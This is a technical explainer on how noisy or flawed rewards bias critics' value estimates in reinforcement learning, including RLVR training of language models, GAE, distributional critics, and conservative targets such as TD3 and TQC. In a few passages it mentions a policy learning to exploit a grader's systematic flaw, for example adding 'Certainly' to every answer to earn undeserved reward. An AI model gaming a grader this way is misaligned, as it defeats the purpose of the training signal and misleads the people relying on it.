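# Conservative and Optimistic Value Estimates under Noisy Rewards

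## Values, critics and noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many of these systems also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead, and they use these predictions, called value estimates, to judge which behaviour to strengthen. A conservative value estimate, which many papers call "pessimistic", is too low, and an optimistic one is too high, whether by accident or by design. Unreliable rewards make both errors harder to avoid because the system learns its predictions from wrong numbers.

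Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can be used to train a language model on mathematics problems. The model writes an answer to each problem one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An automatic grader then compares the final result with a reference solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, though the grader is sometimes wrong.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the problem plus every token so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The current state and action fully determine the next state, because the new token is added to the end of the text.

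### Returns, values and the critic

The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the response. In games or robotics it is a sum of many rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks the later ones. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$, and in the mathematics example every reward before the last is 0, so the return equals the final reward, which is 1 or 0.

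The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy continues from there. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. With 0/1 rewards, both are probabilities. As *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, $V$ is the probability that a continuation of the current text will earn the 1. If the policy finishes a half-written answer 100 times and 70 of the endings pass, $V$ is about 0.7. With an imperfect grader, this is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right.

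Running 100 continuations at every token would take far too much compute, so designers train a second network, the critic (or value model), to estimate $V$ from the text alone. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the critic, which estimates future reward from partial responses, from the grader, which scores complete ones.

The critic is trained to match a number called its target. The simplest target is the return, which is 1 at every token of a response that passes and 0 at every token of one that fails, including any good steps near the start. Although this may look crude for a single response, a squared-error loss pulls the prediction at each state towards the average of its targets over many responses, which is $V$.

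The alternative, bootstrapping, builds the target partly from the critic's own later predictions, for instance $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and the hat marks an estimate. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the textbook phrase "learn a guess from a guess" to describe this. Bootstrapped targets vary less than raw returns, but errors in later predictions carry over into earlier ones.

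### Advantages and GAE

The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better or worse a token did than expected. Training improves the policy by making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The subtracted term, here $V(s)$, is called the baseline.

Neither $Q$ nor $V$ is available exactly. The usual estimator comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and goes by the initials GAE:

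$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Each $\delta$ measures one-step surprise as the reward just received plus the change in predicted value. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum reaches, which trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first $\delta$ counts, so the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction. It has low variance but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $\hat A_t = G_t - \hat V(s_t)$. Errors in the critic then add no bias to the average policy update, but the estimate includes all the randomness of one sampled ending.

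The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether a token becomes more or less likely. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the critic predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.7 after it and 0.2 after the second. The finished answer gets a reward of 0, so the surprises are +0.1, −0.5 and −0.2. The first token's advantage is +0.1 with $\lambda = 0$, which makes the token more likely, but −0.6 with $\lambda = 1$, which makes it less likely.

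Designers often build the critic's target from the same formula, as $\hat V(s_t) + \hat A_t$, so $\lambda$ also decides how much the critic bootstraps. Yuan and colleagues found that this does damage when answers are long. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward's weight in the target falls by 5% for each token that separates it from the current one, to about 0.6% at 100 tokens. They set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target, kept a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy, and trained the critic before the main run. Together these changes raised the score on a US mathematics competition from 5.6, with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) baseline, to 49.0. PPO is a standard algorithm that pairs a policy with a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy.

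Even so, critics for language models are often poor. Wang and colleagues checked one critic's estimates against sampled continuations. In one answer, the chance of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across many answers, the critic predicted the direction of such changes no better than chance, getting 50.34% right early in training and 45.91% at the end.

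Problems like these led many practitioners to drop the critic. The popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue for bringing back the critic as a language model that reasons in text before it scores a partial answer from 0 to 10. They trained ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on one fixed policy and found about the same error at every size.

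### Two jobs for a critic

A critic that estimates $Q$ is usually used to rank actions. In Q-learning, the classic example, the system takes the action with the highest estimate, so errors in the critic can change which action it takes. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.5. If the critic overestimates both by 0.2, the system still picks the better action, but if it overestimates only the second, the system picks the worse one.

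A critic that estimates $V$ mostly serves as a baseline. The policy has already chosen its token, and the critic supplies the standard against which to judge the outcome. Here a wrong estimate does less damage than one might expect. Schulman and colleagues prove that a baseline which depends only on what came before the action leaves the average policy update unchanged, however inaccurate it is. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so a constant push applied to every one of them cancels out:

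$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The result holds for averages over the current policy's own samples, but not necessarily for a single batch. Suppose the true value is 0.5, the critic predicts 0.7 and $\lambda = 1$. A success then has an advantage of +0.3 instead of +0.5, and a failure has −0.7 instead of −0.5, so failures get too much weight. If the critic predicts 0.3, successes get too much weight. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes this asymmetry in PPO critics with 0/1 rewards. As long as the prediction stays between 0 and 1, the error changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

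The same bias in a value estimate can affect rankings and baselines differently. A uniform overestimate leaves a ranking unchanged but makes a baseline too high.

The jobs are harder to separate when $\lambda < 1$, because the estimate of how good a token was then includes $\hat V$ at later states, which contain the token. The guarantee that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy update holds at $\lambda = 1$, which is how Schulman and colleagues state it. Yuan and colleagues argue that it holds at any $\lambda$, but their derivation removes only the baseline term. The later predictions stay in the sum, and their errors bias the update.

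### The return distribution and its quantiles

An ordinary critic outputs one number for a state, the mean return. The return distribution is the spread of returns that could follow from that state. If a grader scores a dialogue model's replies from 0 to 10, a mean of 6 could describe a state from which every reply scores 6, or one from which half score 2 and half score 10. Quantiles distinguish these two states. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the smallest value at or below which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the returns fall, so in the second state the quantile at 0.25 is 2 and the one at 0.75 is 10.

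The modern distributional critic began with three systems built to play Atari games. C51, from Bellemare and colleagues, fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presents QR-DQN, which instead gives each value equal probability and learns the values, using an asymmetric loss whose minimum is a quantile. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) presents IQN, which takes the level $\tau$ as an input and returns the quantile at that level, so it has no fixed set of levels.

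*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites all three as forerunners of its quantile critic for language models trained with noisy rewards. The critic outputs a set of quantiles at each token, and DVPO applies GAE to each one. The policy update uses only the mean of the resulting advantages.

In the mathematics example, returns are either 0 or 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution. With a success probability of 0.7, for instance, the quantiles are 0 up to level 0.3 and 1 above it. Any benefit from a critic with many outputs must then come from easier or better-calibrated training. *Start Classifying* explains the benefit of its own critic this way. That critic predicts a distribution over 101 bins and then converts it to a mean. With the policy update unchanged, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.88% to 18.74%.

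### Three meanings of conservative and optimistic

In the simplest sense, "conservative" and "optimistic" describe the direction of bias in a point estimate. If the true value is 0.7, a critic's prediction of 0.5 is conservative and a prediction of 0.9 is optimistic.

"Conservative" and "optimistic" can also refer to confidence bounds, which reflect a lack of data. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) describes the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, where an exploring system acts on an upper confidence bound for each value and so tries actions it knows little about. A typical bound is the estimated mean plus $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the system's uncertainty about that mean. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains this uncertainty with a biased coin. More flips make the probability of heads more certain,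 but each new flip is as random as before. For the half-written answer with a 0.7 chance of passing, if $\beta = 2$ and 70% of sampled continuations pass, the upper bound is about 0.99 after ten continuations and 0.73 after a thousand, but the outcome of the next one is no easier to predict.

"Conservative" and "optimistic" can also describe an attitude to the spread of outcomes. If one reply always scores 6 and another scores 2 or 10 with equal probability, a risk-averse policy chooses the first, a risk-seeking policy chooses the second, and a risk-neutral policy is indifferent because both average 6. The policies can differ in this way even when the reward distributions are known exactly and no data is missing.

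A quantile critic models the spread of outcomes. Both Dabney papers warn that this differs from uncertainty about the value estimate, so a wide predicted distribution does not mean that the critic has too little data. Learning a distribution also does not determine how the policy treats risk. *Beyond Expected Value*, a 2026 paper on planning nature reserves, tests this directly. A quantile critic improved results while the policy still maximised the mean. Adding an objective based on the worst outcomes did not yet help, because outcomes varied too little.

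A system can be optimistic and pessimistic at once. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) seeks out actions about which it has little data and avoids those with noisy outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise combines optimistic exploration with an aversion to high costs. The meanings do overlap in practice, since a designer can replace the critic's mean with a lower confidence bound or the average of the lower tail. Either one deliberately underestimates the mean.

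### How graders go wrong

A false positive is a reward for a bad response. For example, unit tests can pass a program with a bug that none of them triggers. A false negative is a reward withheld from a good response, as can happen when a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors.

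The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that earn the reward, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that do not. The two rates can differ a great deal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on a set of mathematics problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

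False positives and false negatives can each be random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A person who marks answers and hits the wrong key one time in fifty, whatever is on the screen, makes random errors. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the problem or on other features of the response. A grader that accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" makes systematic false positives, and one that rejects correct answers written in a particular bracket notation makes systematic false negatives.

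*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that real graders err mostly in systematic ways, and it describes a way to catch these errors without a human referee. The method is to rewrite an answer and grade the new version. If the grader rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning, that is a false negative, and if it accepts one that changes the meaning, that is a false positive.

The rates of random errors stay the same throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change, because the policy may learn to write "Certainly" in every answer or to stop using the brackets that made it lose the reward.

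## How noisy rewards make value estimates too high or too low

Random noise pushes estimates up about as often as down, but its effects on a critic often do not average out. A system that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. A grader that sometimes flips a 0/1 reward pulls values towards the middle of the scale. A system that stops trying actions with low estimates never learns which of those estimates were too low. Critics for language models can also be biased by how designers initialise and train them, even when the grader is accurate.

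### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning trains its critic on the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the highest-rated next action. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) showed that this target can be too high on average even if the error in each estimate averages zero.

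Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The true maximum is 0. The highest estimate falls below 0 only when all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 draws. Its average is

$$E\big[\max_i X_i\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

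where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)^9$ is the probability that the other nine estimates are all below $x$. This is a special case of a formula from van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, who relates the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

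The bias shrinks as the estimates improve. If each estimate is the mean of $N$ rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is $1.54/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.15 after 100 rewards per action. The bias also depends on how close the actions are in value. For $n$ equally good actions with errors spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that the maximum is too high by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. If one action is so much better that its error range does not overlap with any other, the average overestimate is zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

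The maximum of the value estimates can be too high even when their errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) considers $m$ equally good actions whose errors sum to exactly zero. Unless every error is zero, at least one is positive, so the highest estimate is above the true value. If the mean squared error is $C$, the overestimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is 1/3 for ten actions and $C = 1$.

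Thrun and Schwartz attributed the noise to neural networks and other approximators that cannot store every value exactly. Van Hasselt showed that random rewards are enough to cause overestimates, even when the system keeps each value in a table. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a minimum overestimate for a simple test problem with normally distributed rewards, which holds for any rule that explores enough.

Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states, because if the value of a state is too high, so is the target for every action that leads to it, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes. Suppose every state has ten actions worth 0, each estimate has an independent standard normal error in addition to any error in its target, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so one step before the end, the target is too high by an average of $0.9 \times 1.54 \approx 1.39$.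 One step earlier the bias is $0.9 \times (1.39 + 1.54) \approx 2.63$, and far from the end it approaches 13.9.

Thrun and Schwartz tested a simulated robot that earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. They also calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions per step, Q-learning can be expected to fail once errors exceed about ±0.009. On such a long path, the correct values of neighbouring states are very close, so a small bias can reverse their order.

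Some systems have no explicit maximum. In robotics, where actions are continuous motor commands, an actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) to output actions that the critic rates highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that this can also cause overestimation. The proof compares two small updates to the same policy. The critic-guided update follows the gradient of the critic's estimate, and the ideal update follows the gradient of the true value. The critic-guided policy therefore has the higher estimated value, while the ideal policy has the higher true value. So if the critic does not underestimate the ideal policy's value on average, it overestimates the critic-guided policy's value.

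Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect by training a standard actor-critic system on two simulated walking tasks. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. They warn of a feedback loop in which the critic's estimate for a poor action is too high, the policy takes that action more often, and the next update reinforces that action.

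Double Q-learning avoids this bias by learning two estimates of each action's value from separate data. It uses one to select the action with the highest estimate and the other to estimate that action's value, so an error that affects the selection does not also inflate the value. The result can still be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the method selects the worse one 30% of the time. The average estimate is then $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$, below the true maximum of 0.6. Van Hasselt proves that the average is never too high if both sets of estimates are unbiased and independent.

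In deep networks, the two estimates are rarely independent. Fujimoto and colleagues found that two critics trained on the same stored data still overestimated, though less than a single critic did. They used the lower of the two estimates as a deliberately conservative target.

### Flipped rewards

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic in PPO learns the average return of the answers that the policy samples, and it never takes a maximum. Noise with a mean of zero would leave this average unchanged, but the noise from flipping a 0/1 reward does not have a mean of zero, because a flip can only lower a 1 and only raise a 0.

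Let $p$ be the true success rate from some state, $\rho_+$ the false positive rate and $\rho_-$ the false negative rate. Correct answers make up a fraction $p$ of the samples, and $1-\rho_-$ of them earn the reward. Wrong answers make up the other $1-p$, and $\rho_+$ of them earn it. The average reward is therefore

$$(1-\rho_-)\,p + \rho_+\,(1-p) = \rho_+ + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

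*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and identifies $J$ as Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. A perfect grader has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the grader accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and below 0 it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

If $\rho_+ = 0.1$ and $\rho_- = 0.3$, then $J = 0.6$. A hard prompt with a true success rate of 0.2 gets a value of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.22$, which is slightly too high. An easy prompt with a true success rate of 0.8 gets 0.58, which is much too low. The learned and true values are equal at $p = \rho_+/(\rho_+ + \rho_-) = 0.25$. The critic's estimates of correctness are optimistic below this success rate and conservative above it.

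Real graders have very different crossing points. The table applies the formula to three pairs of error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The first two appeared earlier, and the third comes from a reward model tested partly on artificially corrupted answers.

| Grader | $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | $J$ | Value learned at $p=0.2$ | Value learned at $p=0.8$ | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
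| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Language model grader | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| AceMath-7B-RM reward model | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

With the rule-based checker, a critic would undervalue every prompt the policy can solve at all. With the language model grader, the critic would overvalue every prompt the policy solves less than about two thirds of the time.

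More data does not reduce this bias, unlike the bias from taking a maximum. The critic correctly predicts the rewards the system will receive, but those rewards differ from correctness. For the same reason, the bias matters less in a baseline. The term $\rho_+$ raises the average reward and the baseline equally, so it cancels in the advantage, leaving $J$, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer.

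The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every prompt, but they may differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If $\rho_+$ stays at 0.1, a hard prompt with $p = 0.2$ then gets a value of 0.18 and an easy prompt with $p = 0.8$ gets 0.82. The bias has reversed, with the hard prompt undervalued and the easy one overvalued.

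In the same study, the grader accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from the strongest. As a policy improves during training, its grader might similarly accept a larger share of its wrong answers, which would raise $\rho_+$ and the values that the critic learns.

### Learning from selective data

A system that learns by trial and error chooses which data it collects. If it overvalues an action, it tries the action again, and the new rewards lower the estimate. But it may stop trying an action it undervalues, so that estimate stays low. Statisticians call the resulting underestimation negative bias in adaptively collected data.

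In a small example, an action earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. The alternative always earns 0.4, and the system's estimate of it is already correct. The system tries the uncertain action once. If the action earns 0, the system drops it for good and its estimate stays at 0. If it earns 1, the system tries it once more and averages the two rewards, which gives an estimate of 1 or 0.5.

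| Rewards | Probability | Final estimate of the action | Higher of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then dropped | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.575 |

Every reward was an unbiased sample, but the average estimate of the action is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Extra tries after a first success lower the average further, because they correct overestimates but not underestimates. If a first success leads to a thousand more tries, the estimate ends near 0.5 in half the runs and at 0 in the other half, so it averages about 0.25.

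The last column of the table shows that, in the same system, the estimate for a given action can be too low on average while the estimate for whichever action looks best is too high. The better action is worth 0.5, but the higher of the two estimates averages 0.575.

Overestimates and underestimates also spread differently. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that overestimates are more likely to pass into other values, because a system that always chooses the highest estimate uses them in its targets. Fujimoto and colleagues make the same argument for preferring underestimates, since the policy avoids actions with low values. Underestimates therefore do less harm to other estimates, but by the same logic they last longer, because the policy seldom tries the actions it undervalues.

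Grader errors make the asymmetry stronger. After a random false positive, the system repeats a bad action and later rewards reveal the mistake, but after a random false negative, it may drop a good action and collect no more evidence about it. Repeating an action does not reveal a systematic false positive. If the grader accepts every answer that contains "Certainly", another such answer earns the same undeserved reward.

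A language model rarely gives an answer zero probability, but it can make one very unlikely. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, GRPO cannot recover a type of answer whose probability has reached zero, because the policy never samples it. A critic has the same problem because it learns only from text the policy generates.

### Language model critics that start too low

Designers often initialise a critic from a reward model, a network that scores complete responses. Yuan and colleagues found that this makes the critic's predictions too low early in a response. A reward model learns to score a response only at its final token, and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic that starts with the same weights therefore predicts low values at the start of an answer and higher values near the end, even where the chance of success has not changed.

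GAE adds these rises in predicted value to the advantages of earlier tokens. Suppose the true value is 0.5 throughout an answer, but the critic predicts 0.1 at the start, 0.3 halfway through and 0.5 at the end. At $\lambda = 1$, the average advantage is +0.4 at the start, +0.2 halfway through and 0 at the end, even though no token raised the expected reward.

Yuan and colleagues measured the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, where earlier tokens had larger positive advantages. The model's answers became much shorter soon after PPO training began, and its scores on competition mathematics fell. The grader scored only the final answer and had no evident bias toward short reasoning, so the researchers attributed the shortening to the advantages.

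Their remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it and train the critic on the actual returns ($\lambda = 1$) until its loss is low, then start updating the policy. In a comparison with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6 on the competition problems. Value pretraining alone raised the score to 29.4, and adding separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic raised it to 41.9.

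The score also depended on the amount of pretraining. After the same number of policy updates, it was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfits beyond 100 steps.

They did not report a run with separate $\lambda$ values but no pretraining. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in a larger system that adds seven changes to PPO. The full system scored 60 on the 2024 competition. Without value pretraining it scored 11, the largest drop from removing any one change, and its answers became short again, as they had under plain PPO. Yue and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping over long answers can worsen the initial bias.

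### Language model critics that change too little

A critic's value estimates can be right on average and still miss how the value changes within an answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an automatic 0/1 reward. They already used $\lambda = 1$ and trained the critic alone for 20 batches before starting policy updates.

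To estimate the true values, they took 64 answers and stopped each at 19 evenly spaced points. From each point they sampled between 128 and 256 continuations and recorded the share that succeeded. These success rates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. When the critic's predictions barely change, its estimates are too low after the step that solves a problem and too high after a fatal mistake.

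Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One begins with the fact that every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the squared-error loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T).$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any change from token to token. Suppose an answer succeeds and the critic correctly predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 along the way. The loss is $0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31$, but a constant prediction of 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.25.

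This explanation is incomplete. Most answers that pass through the 0.2 state fail, and on those answers predicting 0.2 gives a lower loss than predicting 0.5. With enough data, the loss is still lowest at the true values, as *Start Classifying* also stresses. The variance term can explain why a critic learns changes in value slowly or poorly from limited data, but it does not make a flat critic optimal.

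The other explanation is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so they have similar internal representations and produce similar updates. Training on all of them therefore pushes their predictions in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this similarity decreased with the distance between tokens. They also trained critics on grid mazes of increasing size with the same settings, and the predictions became flatter and less accurate as the maze grew.

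To fix this, they train the critic at only three points in each answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, plus an extra point near the end of long answers. The squared error in the predicted changes fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.60% to 45.57% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.50% to 50.51% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

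Neither explanation fully accounts for the tests of where to place the points. Three random points gave an accuracy of 36.59%, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though three random tokens from a long answer are rarely neighbours and limit the variance term just as much as three fixed ones. The position of the points must therefore matter for another reason. Part of the reason may be that the points need to cover the ending, since removing the extra late point raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.12% to 18.33%.

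### Categorical and squared-error critics

The categorical critic from *Start Classifying* has 101 bins spanning −0.1 to 1.1. Its target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, covering two or three bins, and its loss is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The study compares it with a standard critic that minimises squared error.

To test the critics, the researchers took 7,680 partial answers to competition problems and estimated the true success rate of each from 256 continuations. The squared-error critic overvalued partial answers that were likely to fail and undervalued those that were likely to succeed. The categorical critic was closer to the true rates in both cases. Its Brier score, a squared-error measure for predicted probabilities, was 19.4% lower overall. The gap was widest where the true success rate was below one half, where the categorical critic scored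 0.121 and the squared-error critic scored 0.296.

The squared-error critic's bias follows the same pattern as the bias from flipped rewards, although its rewards came from a rule-based check of the final answer. The two biases could combine if the grader were imperfect. If the grader lowers an easy prompt's average reward from 0.8 to 0.58, a critic that also undervalues likely successes would predict less than 0.58.

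The two critics also produced different advantages. Late in training, at step 300, the squared-error critic gave successful answers an average advantage of +0.227 and failed ones −0.597, a failure-to-success ratio of 2.63 in magnitude. The categorical critic gave +0.458 and −0.466. The squared-error critic's imbalance was in the opposite direction at step 30, when its ratio was only 0.134 because it predicted low values for nearly everything.

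A ratio near 1 doesn't by itself show that a critic is accurate. On a problem with a true success rate of 0.7, a perfect critic would give successes +0.3 and failures −0.7 at the start of the answer, which is a ratio of 2.33. The comparison with sampled continuations is therefore better evidence that the squared-error critic was biased.

Further tests suggest that classification alone does not explain the improvement. With 0/1 rewards, the policy trained with a two-bin critic, one bin for success and one for failure, averaged 15.50% accuracy over five benchmarks, against 15.88% with squared error. With 101 bins and the whole target in a single bin, accuracy was 14.86%. Splitting the target between two neighbouring bins gave 17.55%, and the bell curve gave 18.74%. Wider bell curves gave 17.00% and 16.48%, so the amount of smoothing also matters.

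## Conservative estimates: minima, lower bounds and worst-case targets

The usual remedy for overestimation is to train the critic on a deliberately low target. The main methods differ in how much they subtract and which estimates they lower most. The case for them is strongest when the system must learn from a fixed dataset.

### The minimum of several critics

Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced as part of an algorithm called TD3, trains two critics on one shared target. The target uses the lower of their two estimates for the policy's next action:

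$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\ \hat Q_2(s',a')\big), \qquad a' = \pi(s').$$

If the two estimates of a fixed action have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, their minimum is too low by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\sigma$ on average. With three critics the bias is $-0.85\sigma$, and with ten it is $-1.54\sigma$, as large as the upward bias of the maximum of ten. Bootstrapping accumulates this bias just as it accumulates overestimates. With two critics, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same $\sigma$ everywhere, the target for a state far from the end of the episode is too low by about $0.9 \times 0.56\sigma / 0.1 \approx 5.1\sigma$.

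In practice, the policy selects an action that the first critic rates highly, rather than a fixed one. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The first critic's highest estimate averages 1.54. If the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate of that action averages 0, and the lower of the two estimates averages −0.05. If the two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate averages 0.77 and the lower of the two averages about 0.67. Taking the minimum therefore works well only when the critics have different errors, and critics trained on the same stored data share many errors.

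Fujimoto and colleagues accept the risk of underestimation because the shared target can never exceed the ordinary target from the first critic. They also point out that the expected minimum falls as the errors grow, so the target favours states whose value estimates have smaller errors. If two states are both worth 0.6 and the errors have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2, the minimum averages 0.59 for the first state and 0.49 for the second.

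To measure the minimum's contribution, an ablation removed it from TD3 and kept the other changes. The table gives average returns over ten runs on four simulated movement tasks.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates made a very large difference on Ant and slightly lowered the return on HalfCheetah. In those experiments, the policy was trained to choose actions with high estimated values. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ does not train its policy this way, so taking the minimum would mainly lower the baseline.

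The minimum of two numbers equals their mean minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is also their standard deviation. This suggests a more general target, which Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, write as

$$\hat Q_\beta(s,a) = \operatorname{mean}_i \hat Q_i(s,a) - \beta \operatorname{std}_i \hat Q_i(s,a).$$

With two critics, $\beta = 1$ gives the minimum and $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias is $-0.56\beta\sigma$, so $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the estimate by $0.28\sigma$ on average. With more than two critics, $\beta = 1$ usually subtracts less than taking the minimum does. For example, estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.52, while their minimum is 0.5. Some methods adjust $\beta$ during training.

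The standard deviation in this formula measures disagreement between critics, which can be small when both are wrong. If a grader accepts every answer that contains "Certainly", both critics learn the same inflated value for such answers, and the formula subtracts almost nothing.

### Dropping the top quantiles

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, raise two objections to the minimum. It is coarse, because a designer cannot use two and a half critics, and it is wasteful, because it ignores every estimate except the lowest. Their method, TQC (truncated quantile critics), trains five critics that each predict 25 quantiles of the return. It pools the 125 values for the next state and action, sorts them and drops the highest few, typically ten. The remaining values $z_{(1)} \le \dots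 \le z_{(115)}$ form the target distribution, with

$$y_i = r + \gamma z_{(i)}(s',a'), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 115.$$

This leaves out a term that encourages varied behaviour. The policy update uses the mean of all 125 quantiles, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and truncating again would lower the estimate a second time.

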